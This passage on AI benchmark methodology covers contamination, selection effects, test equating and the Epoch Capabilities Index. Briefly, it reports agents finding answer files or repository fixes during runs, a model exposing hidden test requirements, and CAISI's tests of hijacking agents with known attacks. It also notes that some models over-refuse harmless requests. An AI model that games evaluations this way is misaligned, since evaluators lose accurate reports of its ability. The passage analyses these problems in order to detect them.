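METR (2026) describes the suite as about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, usually with eight attempts at each task. A model that solves one task in a family will probably solve others, so the suite provides less information than 230 unrelated tasks would. If every family had m tasks, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same family, the variance of the mean score would grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 2.9 and ρ = 0.5, that factor is about 1.9, making the suite equivalent to roughly 120 independent tasks. METR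 accounts for this by resampling whole families as well as tasks and runs.

### What a report must state

Readers can make these checks only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. Batzner and colleagues collected results for more than 22,000 models in 31 formats and found that most of this detail is missing. Averaged over the formats, only 27% of results include the platform that ran the model, and 23% include the temperature or the token limit. If every result counts equally, the platform is missing or unknown for 98% of them.

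Their remedy, Every Eval Ever, is a public database with a standard record for each evaluation run.

| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, their relationship to the developer, and where the result comes from |
| Model | The model's name and the provider or software that ran it |
| Configuration | Temperature, number of samples and other settings |
| Results | The metric, its range, whether higher is better, and the uncertainty |
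| Individual results (optional) | The prompt, output and score for each task |

*Perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, depends on the unit used for averaging. For Llama-2-7B, it is 5.47 averaged over tokens and 8.79 averaged over words, though the model's total error is the same. A table headed "perplexity" could contain either value. Where two records conflict, as for LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both along with their settings.

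Individual results can reveal faults that a total score hides. Batzner and colleagues re-ran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared each answer with the official records. On one benchmark, a Pythia model's official answers were empty and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers. On another, the two runs had drawn different examples from the same data, so their scores weren't comparable. They caution that the cause of such problems can't always be identified if details of how the model ran are missing.

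A completed record may still not show what the evaluator wanted to find out. OpenAI's list of requirements therefore starts with the claim being tested and whether the evaluation compares systems, looks for a system's best performance or tests its safeguards. The list also includes the harness, tools and safeguards; the budget in tokens, attempts, time and money; and how refusals and confirmed cheating affected the score. For a comparison, the evaluator should also report the number of tasks and runs, any excluded tasks, and the standard errors of each score and of the difference between them.

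If an evaluator publishes results for every task, a later model may train on the questions and answers. Epoch publishes full logs for most of its own tests but makes visitors solve a puzzle first, to keep out automated programs. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it shows the models' work on only ten public questions.

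## Checking that the evaluation set was held out

An evaluation set is *held out* for a system if nobody used it to build that system, either directly or by repeatedly selecting versions that scored well on it. The same set can be held out for one model and not for another, for instance if its answers appeared online after the first model's training and before the second's. A system that has been exposed to the answers can score well without being able to do the tasks.

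The best-known cause is *contamination* of the training data. Developers train on text from public websites, which may include the test's tasks or answers. An agent can also find the answers during the run. OpenAI warns about web browsing, answer files left in the test environment, and a project's version history, which can contain the fix the agent is supposed to write. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent this, so the evaluator has to remove such sources and read the agent's logs. Selection is harder to notice. If a developer tests many versions of a system on the set and releases the one that scores best, the set has influenced the system even if no answer leaked.

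### Equal and unequal exposure

Let T be the score a system would get without any of this help, and e the amount that exposure or selection adds. The difference between two systems' scores is then

S(A) − S(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [e(A) − e(B)]

As with a grader's severity, an equal gain cancels in the difference but makes any claim about level too high.

Two systems exposed to the same leaked tasks don't always gain equally, though. Suppose a fifth of the tasks leaked to both systems, and each now gets all of those right. A system that would have solved 70% scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 70 = 76%, and one that would have solved 60% scores 68%. The ranking stays the same, but the lead shrinks from 10 points to 8 because the weaker system had more to gain.

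Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined how often models' exposure to test questions differs enough to change a ranking. They used existing results from 47 public models that had answered both original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording than on a paraphrase. To test this measure, they applied it to models other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions increased the advantage of the original wording by 18.7 points, while training on legitimate practice questions left it almost unchanged.

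Among the 47 public models, rankings on the originals and the paraphrases had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could have detected a larger effect, since one of the deliberately contaminated models fell 17 places on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Still, a change of three places can reverse the order of two neighbouring models. The models are also old (Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, for example), and the measure does not detect models that trained on the paraphrases.

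*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports much more unequal exposure in four recent base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same test with their answers, in one case copying a typo. The researchers counted a task as leaked only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with the leaked tasks marked wrong.

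| Base model | Reported average | Leaked tasks marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the adjustment assumes that it would have failed every leaked task. On GSM8K, 80.1% of the problems leaked, and the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2 to 17.2. Those 17.2 points all come from the 19.9% of problems that didn't leak, so ERNIE solved about 86% of them, roughly 5 points below its reported score. The 86% may be too high, because the strict matching rule could have missed some memorised problems. Still, giving no credit for leaked problems explains much of ERNIE's drop, but the models' exposure to those problems was so unequal that its original first place isn't credible evidence that it is the best model.

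A developer can also search the training data for overlap with the evaluation set. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) does this for one round of training and compares the model's benchmark scores before and after that round. On one benchmark, 27 tasks shared strings with the training text, but these were stock strings such as field names and timestamps. Without those tasks, the model still gained 11 points. The search doesn't cover data from earlier training, but earlier exposure to the benchmark raises both scores, so most of its effect cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

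### Picking the best of many versions

Selection can raise a score even if every version of a system is equally good. Suppose a developer has 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores them on 200 tasks. Each score then has a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

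70 + 1.87 × 3.2 ≈ 76%

The extra 6 points are luck, and the chosen version would be expected to score 70% on new tasks.

All the versions run on the same 200 tasks, so their errors aren't independent. If the set contains many easy tasks, every version's score rises, which gives the developer no reason to prefer one version to another. Only the errors that differ between versions can affect which one the developer selects. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected gain from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

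| Versions tried | Expected best, independent errors | Expected best, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 76.1% | 74.3% |
| 100 | 78.1% | 75.7% |

A company that tried 20 versions and reported the best score would have a false lead of 4 to 6 points over an equally good competitor that tried one. If both tried 20 under the same conditions, the expected gains would cancel in the comparison, but both scores would still be too high. Real versions also differ in quality, so the version with the best score is usually better as well as luckier, and only the part of its gain that comes from luck is false.

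The remedy is to use one set for selection and report the score on another. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this when it tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents. For each model, it used a development set to pick the most successful of 31 known attacks, then measured that attack's success rate on a separate test set.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model puts the model level with the leading US models on a range of tests. CAISI found worse results on some tests that the report had left out, including a held-out software test called PortBench. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it couldn't have picked them based on how badly DeepSeek scored. The difference might come from selective reporting, exposure to the better-known tests, or DeepSeek being weaker at the skills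 that the other tests measure.

### Tests rebuilt from the same recipe

If a test has become too familiar, researchers can build a new one in the same way and score the same systems on it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for two image-recognition tests that researchers had been tuning their models on for almost ten years. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photos from the same website and a similar period, and hired online workers to check the labels using instructions close to the originals. For CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures, they collected 2,000 new images.

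Every model's accuracy fell on the new tests, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the rankings hardly changed. On ImageNet, the top model fell to third, the fourth-placed model became first, and AlexNet, an early network, stayed in 64th place.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were probably harder, not because years of tuning had fitted the models to the old ones. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Instead, models that scored higher on the old tests lost less. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.11 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old CIFAR-10 test went with 1.69. They also built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photos, which differed in how consistently workers had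 matched the photos to their labels. Average accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points compared with the old test, so a detail of the labelling could move scores by about 14 points. The experiment doesn't rule out that tuning had raised all the models' scores by the same amount, which would have left the ranking intact.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K with 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers to the original, then checked the difficulty in other ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models released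 before GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models lost up to 8 points on the new problems, and the drops were concentrated in certain families, particularly Phi and Mistral. The leading models at the time hardly dropped. GSM8K could therefore misrank a Phi model against a leading company's model with a similar score, whereas on ImageNet nearly all the models fell by similar amounts. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

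Zhang and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to generate the text of the GSM8K test, because a high likelihood could indicate that the model had seen the test. Models with a higher likelihood tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose. One of the models with the largest drops had a fairly low likelihood, and one family had trained on a few of the test problems without any noticeable drop. The researchers suspect that some developers chose model versions by their GSM8K scores or trained on problems very similar to those in the test.

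### Reading a gap between public and private scores

Many newer benchmarks publish some of their tasks and keep others private. Suppose system A scores 80 on the public tasks and 70 on the private ones, while B scores 75 and 71. A's 10-point drop isn't all evidence of exposure, because the private tasks may be harder. If B's 4-point drop measures that difficulty, the unexplained part of A's is

(80 − 70) − (75 − 71) = 6 points

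This assumes that B had no exposure and that, without exposure, A would also have lost 4 points. If B was exposed, that explains part of its 4-point drop, and the 6 points measure only how much more A benefited. The private tasks might also include more of the work that B is good at.

Even when the private tasks are harder for every system, strong and weak systems don't lose the same number of points. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. In a simple model from Recht and colleagues, each system has a skill s, each task has a difficulty τ, and the chance of success is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Making every task harder by the same amount moves all systems the same distance down this curve, which is steep in the middle and almost flat near the top. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the four CIFAR-10 scores gives a shift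 of about 0.45 for both models, so the same increase in difficulty can explain both the 2.9-point loss and the 12.5-point loss.

For A and B, the adjustment is small. B's fall from 75 to 71 is a drop of 0.12 on the probit scale. The same drop would take A from 80 to 76.4, so A's unexplained loss is 6.4 points instead of 6. Chance matters more, because with 200 public and 200 private tasks and independent errors, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 6.2 points. With 2,000 of each, it falls to 2.0. Giving both systems the same tasks reduces the standard error somewhat, but a few hundred tasks are rarely enough to detect an exposure effect of this size.

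A small gap doesn't rule out exposure, because training on leaked tasks can also raise scores on tasks that weren't leaked. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately trained some of its English and French models on benchmark questions. Scores also rose on some benchmarks left out of that training, by up to 17 points on CareQA. If the private tasks resemble the public ones, training on the public tasks could raise both scores.

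The best way to separate difficulty from exposure is to measure the gap in systems that can't have seen either set. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, Xiao and Cheng found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases than on the originals. Without that baseline, they would have concluded that nearly every model had memorised the test. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) built such a baseline into *GIM*, a reasoning benchmark from Meta. They kept all 820 problems private until they had scored the first models, then published 615 and held back 205. Any gap between the two sets in those first results must come from difficulty or chance, and an evaluator can subtract it from the gap for a later model.

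Other recent gaps are harder to interpret. In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), which tests agents on long programming tasks, the best model solved 43.6% of the public tasks, while the best models solved less than 20% of those from private commercial software. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of companies' code, but models may also have seen the public tasks in training. The two scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

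*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) reports a similar drop, from 43.2% on SWE-bench Verified to 19.25% on newer tasks. The best combination of agent and model solved 22.96% of the newer tasks from projects in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects had less code. Familiarity with the projects might explain this 4-point difference, but it would leave most of the 24-point drop unexplained.

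Another check is to change familiar tasks slightly and see whether scores drop. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The paper interprets both drops as a sign of overfitting, but the modified tasks may be harder. Kimi lost only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek, which could easily be chance with 89 tasks.

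The stronger evidence against Kimi is in its outputs. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden tests check a pitch range for each voice that isn't in the instructions. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges. In normal runs, it stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge made these counts, so some of the nine may be false positives.

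### SWE-bench Verified: exposure and faulty tests

Grading errors and exposure together distorted scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examined 138 of the 500 bug-fixing tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the reviews found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

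| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | They require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions |
| The tests check something the task didn't ask for | 18.8% | The task describes one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

These faults lower scores, because a system can fix the bug correctly and still fail. The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of them were solvable from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so little room was left to measure progress. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked the tasks most likely to be faulty.

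To test for exposure, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini did so from little more than a task's number. GPT-5 had access to the correct fixes and might have leaked them, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled, so the examples can't be used to estimate how much the scores rose.

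Exposure to a task during training especially helps a system when the task is faulty, because a system that remembers the original fix may know a requirement that the description leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning included a statement that a later version of the software had added it.

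Suppose two equally skilled systems each solve 376 (90%) of the 418 tasks that OpenAI didn't find faulty. The one with no exposure solves none of the 82 faulty tasks and scores 75.2%. The other has memorized the missing requirement for 31 of them and scores 81.4%. The faulty tests lower both scores by up to 16 points, which alone wouldn't affect the comparison, but exposure restores 6 of those points to one system. Correcting the tests would remove this advantage, but a system could still reproduce a memorized fix that it couldn't have worked out.

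OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because it had found fewer and milder signs of exposure there. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Some had the same faults as before. Others had tests that checked too little and accepted incomplete fixes, which raises scores. The best models had reached 80.3%, but only about 70% of the tasks weren't broken, so the models must have passed some broken tasks through weak tests, good guesses or prior exposure.

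A revised edition of SWE-Bench Pro has 642 tasks, but the Nemotron researchers still had to leave out 7 whose reference solutions failed the new tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives separate scores for the original edition and for a hard subset of the revised one. This is the right practice because a score labelled only "SWE-Bench Pro" could now come from either edition.

### What a private set costs

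Keeping tasks private is the most direct protection against contamination, but it also excludes outsiders who might find mistakes in them. Experts had screened every task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but it was public for 18 months before OpenAI published an audit that found faults. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro covered the public tasks, so similar faults in the private ones could go unnoticed for longer. Outsiders also can't repeat an evaluation that uses private tasks. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills with a private set and a public leaderboard, releases only sample questions and acknowledges that this makes its results harder to reproduce.

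Access to private problems is also unequal. Meta owns GIM's and builds Muse Spark, one of the models on GIM's leaderboard. Patel and colleagues state that none of the models on the first leaderboard could have trained on the problems. For later models, competitors will have to trust that Meta keeps its benchmark team and its training data separate. An independent owner avoids this conflict of interest but still has to send the tasks to a company's servers to test a closed model. GIM relies on agreements that forbid the companies from training on what they receive. Zhang and colleagues also left a few problems out of the test in case the others leaked this way.

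Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from different families reached 95% on it. Setting a date in advance seems a good compromise, because the set stays private while it is in use and outsiders can check it afterwards. Letting independent reviewers inspect the tasks under a confidentiality agreement would catch some errors sooner. Once the owner publishes the old tasks, later models need new ones. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that scores on the new tasks must be linked to the old scores before anyone can compare them over time.

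## Comparing scores from different evaluation sets

If one model scores 88% on one benchmark and another scores 50% on a different one, the 38-point gap could come from the models, the benchmarks or both. Educational testers have the same problem when students sit different versions of an exam. They call converting scores from one version to another *equating* only if people can use the two scores interchangeably afterward, and they usually list five requirements for it.

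| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same skill |
| Equal reliability | Chance affects both scores equally |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other test and back gives the original score |
| Indifference | No test-taker has a reason to prefer one of the tests |
| Population invariance | The same conversion holds for every group of test-takers |

Symmetry is the only requirement that depends on the conversion method alone, so an analyst can always meet it. The offset, linear and equipercentile conversions are symmetric, but a prediction isn't. In the earlier example with two graders, where the correlation was 0.5, a mark of 75 from B gave a predicted mark of 85 from A. Predicting B's mark from A's 85 gives 60 + 0.5 × (10 / 20) × 15 = 63.75, not 75.

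Pairs of AI benchmarks usually do not meet the other four requirements. A bug-fixing benchmark and a set of science questions measure different skills, and even two mathematics benchmarks may test calculation, proof and recall in different proportions.

Benchmarks also range from a few dozen tasks to many thousands, and chance affects scores much more on the small ones. Suppose a customer accepts any system that scores at least 50%, and a developer's system can solve 45% of tasks of this kind. The system has about a 32% chance of reaching 50% on a test with 40 tasks, but less than a 0.1% chance on an equally difficult test with 1,000 tasks, so the developer would much rather take the short one. Frederic Lord, who wrote the paper on football numbers, later proved that two tests with any measurement error meet the indifference requirement exactly only if they are already interchangeable without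 a conversion. Testers therefore try to meet it approximately.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, propose measuring population invariance by computing the conversion separately for each group of test-takers and taking the root-mean-square difference from the overall conversion. Suppose a coding score of 70 corresponds to a vision score of 40 among one company's models and 60 among another's. A conversion based on both companies might give 50, which is off by 10 points for each company.

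If the groups' conversion lines are parallel, the groups' averages on the two tests are enough to calculate the measure. A family of models that is half a standard deviation above average on both tests has the same conversion line as the overall one. If the family is half a standard deviation above average on coding and 0.3 standard deviations below average on vision, its conversion line is 0.8 standard deviations away from the overall one.

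### Collecting data that can link two tests

In the simplest design that Moses describes, the *single group*, the same people take both tests. They may do better on the second test because of practice, or worse because they are tired, so testers often have half of them take the tests in the opposite order. A language model that keeps no memory between runs doesn't have this problem. METR used a single group when it re-estimated 14 models on its new suite.

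With *randomly equivalent groups*, testers split a large population in half at random and give each half a different test. Any large difference between the two sets of scores then comes from the tests. This works for exams with thousands of candidates but not for thirty AI models, because the difference in average ability between two random groups of 15 has a standard error of 0.37 standard deviations.

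If the groups differ in ability, both can take a shared set of *anchor tasks* as well as their own test. Suppose one group of models averages 70% on benchmark X and another averages 70% on benchmark Y. On the anchor tasks, the first group averages 60% and the second 40%. The first group is more capable, so X must be harder than Y. The anchor tasks should have a similar mix of tasks to both tests, because an anchor made up only of coding tasks would measure only the difference in coding ability.

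Most AI models have public results on only some benchmarks, so an analyst has to use whatever overlap exists. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) links two leaderboards for MMLU's exam questions through 22 models that appear on both. This puts models that appear on only one leaderboard, such as an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, on the same scale as the rest. But one leaderboard recorded the probability that a model gave to each option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. The shared models link the leaderboards reliably only if this difference affects all models alike, and the paper doesn't claim that the two procedures measure the same thing.

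### The common scale that a US committee rejected

In 1997, American politicians debated a proposed voluntary national test for schools. Its supporters thought only a new test could make results comparable across the country, while opponents suggested linking the tests states already used. Congress asked the National Research Council whether a single scale could connect state and commercial tests with each other and with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a survey that tests samples of students.

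The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) concluded that it wasn't feasible to put the full range of tests on a single scale, or to report individual students' results from all of them on the NAEP scale.

The committee's reasons were close to the requirements for equating. Tests of the same subject differed in content, format, margin of error and use. When a test has serious consequences for schools, teachers prepare students for it, so its scores can rise without a similar rise on other tests, and an old conversion is no longer accurate. NAEP posed another difficulty because each student answers only part of it and gets no individual score. The committee accepted that one could link two very similar tests for some limited purposes. In the National Research Council's view, it was ultimately up to policymakers and educators to decide how much imprecision to tolerate.

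Most of these reasons also apply to AI benchmarks, and developers tune models to well-known benchmarks much as teachers teach to the test. But the committee had to consider individual students, most of whom had taken only one of the tests, whereas an AI model can take dozens. When an index combines many results, errors in individual links partly cancel. The report is therefore a stronger argument against converting a single benchmark score into another than against common scales in general.

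### A curve from capability to score

*Item response theory* is a family of formulas that relate a test-taker's chance of answering a question correctly to the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The same formulas can treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Each model then has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function that also converts reward differences into preference rates. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Solving for the capability of a model with a score of s gives

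C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Suppose the first of two benchmarks has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model that scores 73% on it has a capability of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. If the same model scores 27% on the second benchmark, which also has a slope of 1, then the second benchmark's difficulty is 1 − ln(0.27 / 0.73), or about 2. These values determine the expected score on each benchmark at each capability.

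| Capability | First benchmark (D = 0) | Second benchmark (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% |

The two models at the start of the section, with 88% on one benchmark and 50% on the other, would therefore be about equally capable.

One shared model isn't enough to tell whether the slopes are equal. If the second benchmark had a slope of 2, the shared model's score of 27% would imply a difficulty of 1.5, and a score of 50% on that benchmark would be equivalent to 82% on the first, instead of 88%. Testing a second shared model could show which slope is right. If it scored 95% on the first benchmark, it should score 73% on the second if the slope there is 1, and 95% if the slope is 2.

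Slopes differ in practice. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On Epoch's scale, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a score from 50% to 60% therefore takes about 5 points of capability on WeirdML and about 2 on ARC-AGI, so equal percentage-point gains don't indicate equal gains in capability.

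A percentage point also represents a much larger difference in capability near the ceiling. On the first benchmark in the example, going from 50% to 51% requires 0.04 units of capability, while going from 98% to 99% requires 0.70, almost 18 times as much. Capability estimates are also less certain near the ceiling, even though the scores themselves vary less by chance. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the score is 1.0 point at 98% and 3.5 points at 50%. For a score s on n tasks, the standard error of the capability is about 1 / √(ns(1 − s)) when the slope is 1, which gives 0.51 at 98% and 0.14 at 50%. Faulty tasks can also make a model near the ceiling look less capable than it is. If 2% of the tasks are impossible, even a perfect model gets an estimated capability of only 3.9.

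Epoch includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's scores are between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range still count for the models that qualify.

Multiple-choice tests need another adjustment, because a model can get 25% on four-option questions by guessing. A common version of the formula adds a floor c:

score = c + (1 − c)σ(α(C − D))

With a floor of 25%, a score of 40% is 15 of the 75 points above the floor, or 20%. With a slope of 1, this puts the model's capability 1.39 below the benchmark's difficulty. The formula without a floor would put it 0.41 below.

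### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied this curve to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The researchers had 1,324 scores, or about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together with a least-squares fit. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch updates as results come in.

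As with rewards, the scores alone don't determine where zero is on the scale. They don't determine its unit either, since dividing every capability and difficulty by 2 and doubling every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. These numbers mean little by themselves, so Ho and colleagues suggest comparing other gaps with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about halfway between them. The public index uses a different scale, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

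The curve fits the scores reasonably well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers fitted the curve to these same scores, so it would probably match new scores less closely. A better test is whether the capabilities predict METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the rest. Scores on individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%.

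The formula is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives 181 minutes for GPT-5, between METR's estimates on its old suite (138) and its new one (214). Anyone predicting horizons on the new suite should refit the formula.

Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Few models do well on these benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve and contain little information about where its middle is.

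Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Because most models lack scores on most of the benchmarks, a model's estimated capability depends on which ones it was tested on. Suppose a model's capability is 2.4 on coding and 2.0 on images. Its estimate would be about 2.4 if it were tested only on coding benchmarks and about 2.0 if it were tested only on image benchmarks. They estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 a year, so this difference equals almost nine months' progress.

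Many of the scores come from outside sources, which don't always use the same harness for every model on a benchmark. Developers' own reports may include only their best results. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in its *FAQ* and says it reduces the bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

The last limit is that the fit uses one average score per benchmark, not the answers to each question. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would therefore double its influence on the index, even though no model had answered any new questions.

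### Why old values move

Epoch fits the whole index again when it adds models or results, so a model's value can change even if its own scores haven't. The two fixed models can cause such changes. On the WinoGrande scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, and OpenAI's o3 has 2.51. If that version of Sonnet and GPT-5 are set to 130 and 150, o3 gets

130 + 20 × (2.51 − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81) = 146.7

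If new benchmark results raised GPT-5's capability from 2.65 to 2.75 and changed nothing else, GPT-5 would stay at 150 by definition and o3 would fall to 144.9. Because two models' scores are fixed, Epoch's published intervals show no uncertainty for them, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

Values from one edition of the index are comparable with each other, but not necessarily with those from another edition. In June 2026, ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. To compare a newer model with either of them, a reader should take all the values from the current edition. A one-point lead is small. By Epoch's published slopes, one point of ECI corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI near the middle of its curve, and about 2 on WeirdML.

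### When one number is too few

How well a single scale works depends on the benchmarks in it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences in the models' abilities and fitted the data poorly, while three factors explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77), so the same change in a model could count as both an improvement and a decline on a single safety scale.

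Estimating a separate capability for each kind of task avoids this problem. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) fits one value per domain, and Epoch AI publishes indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general index. Epoch AI's domain indices use the same scale as the general one, so a model with a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general value of 160.

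However, each extra dimension has to be estimated from the same limited data. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, rebuilt the index with four dimensions, including "fluid intelligence" and agentic capabilities. Four of its ten runs reached a different solution from the rest, which shifted the dates when models were expected to overtake groups of people by months or years.

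### How much to trust the fitted scales

The usual alternative to a fitted scale is to average the available scores, but this fails badly when models have taken different tests. In the example above, a model that took only the easy benchmark would average 88%, and an equally capable one that took only the hard benchmark would average 50%. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that simple averages can be very inaccurate when many scores are missing and the tasks differ in difficulty. It recommends reporting item response estimates alongside the averages but says the method still needs testing on real results.

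*Position* (2025) objects that this kind of ability exists only relative to a chosen formula. Suppose a test has two questions with a difficulty of 0, one with a slope of 2 and one with a slope of 0.5. One model gets only the steep question right, and another gets only the shallow one right. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first model's answers are most likely at an ability of +0.86 and the second's at −0.86, because the formula gives more weight to the steep question. That weighting may be right if the shallow question is ambiguous. But a user whose work is split evenly between the two kinds of question would find the models equally useful.

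Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, show how much this matters on real benchmarks, using more than 3,000 models' answers to individual questions. They divided each benchmark into sets of at least 100 questions and fitted a curve with a guessing floor to each set, so each set had its own zero and unit. Because every model had answered every question, they could put the sets on one scale by linearly converting the models' abilities.

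The fit was acceptable or good on all five benchmarks. Between 23% and 31% of the models moved by more than ten places when they were ranked by ability instead of accuracy. This change may have little practical importance, because ten places is only a third of one percent of the list and many neighbouring models have almost the same accuracy. The method also needs complete data, which public results from different benchmarks almost never provide.

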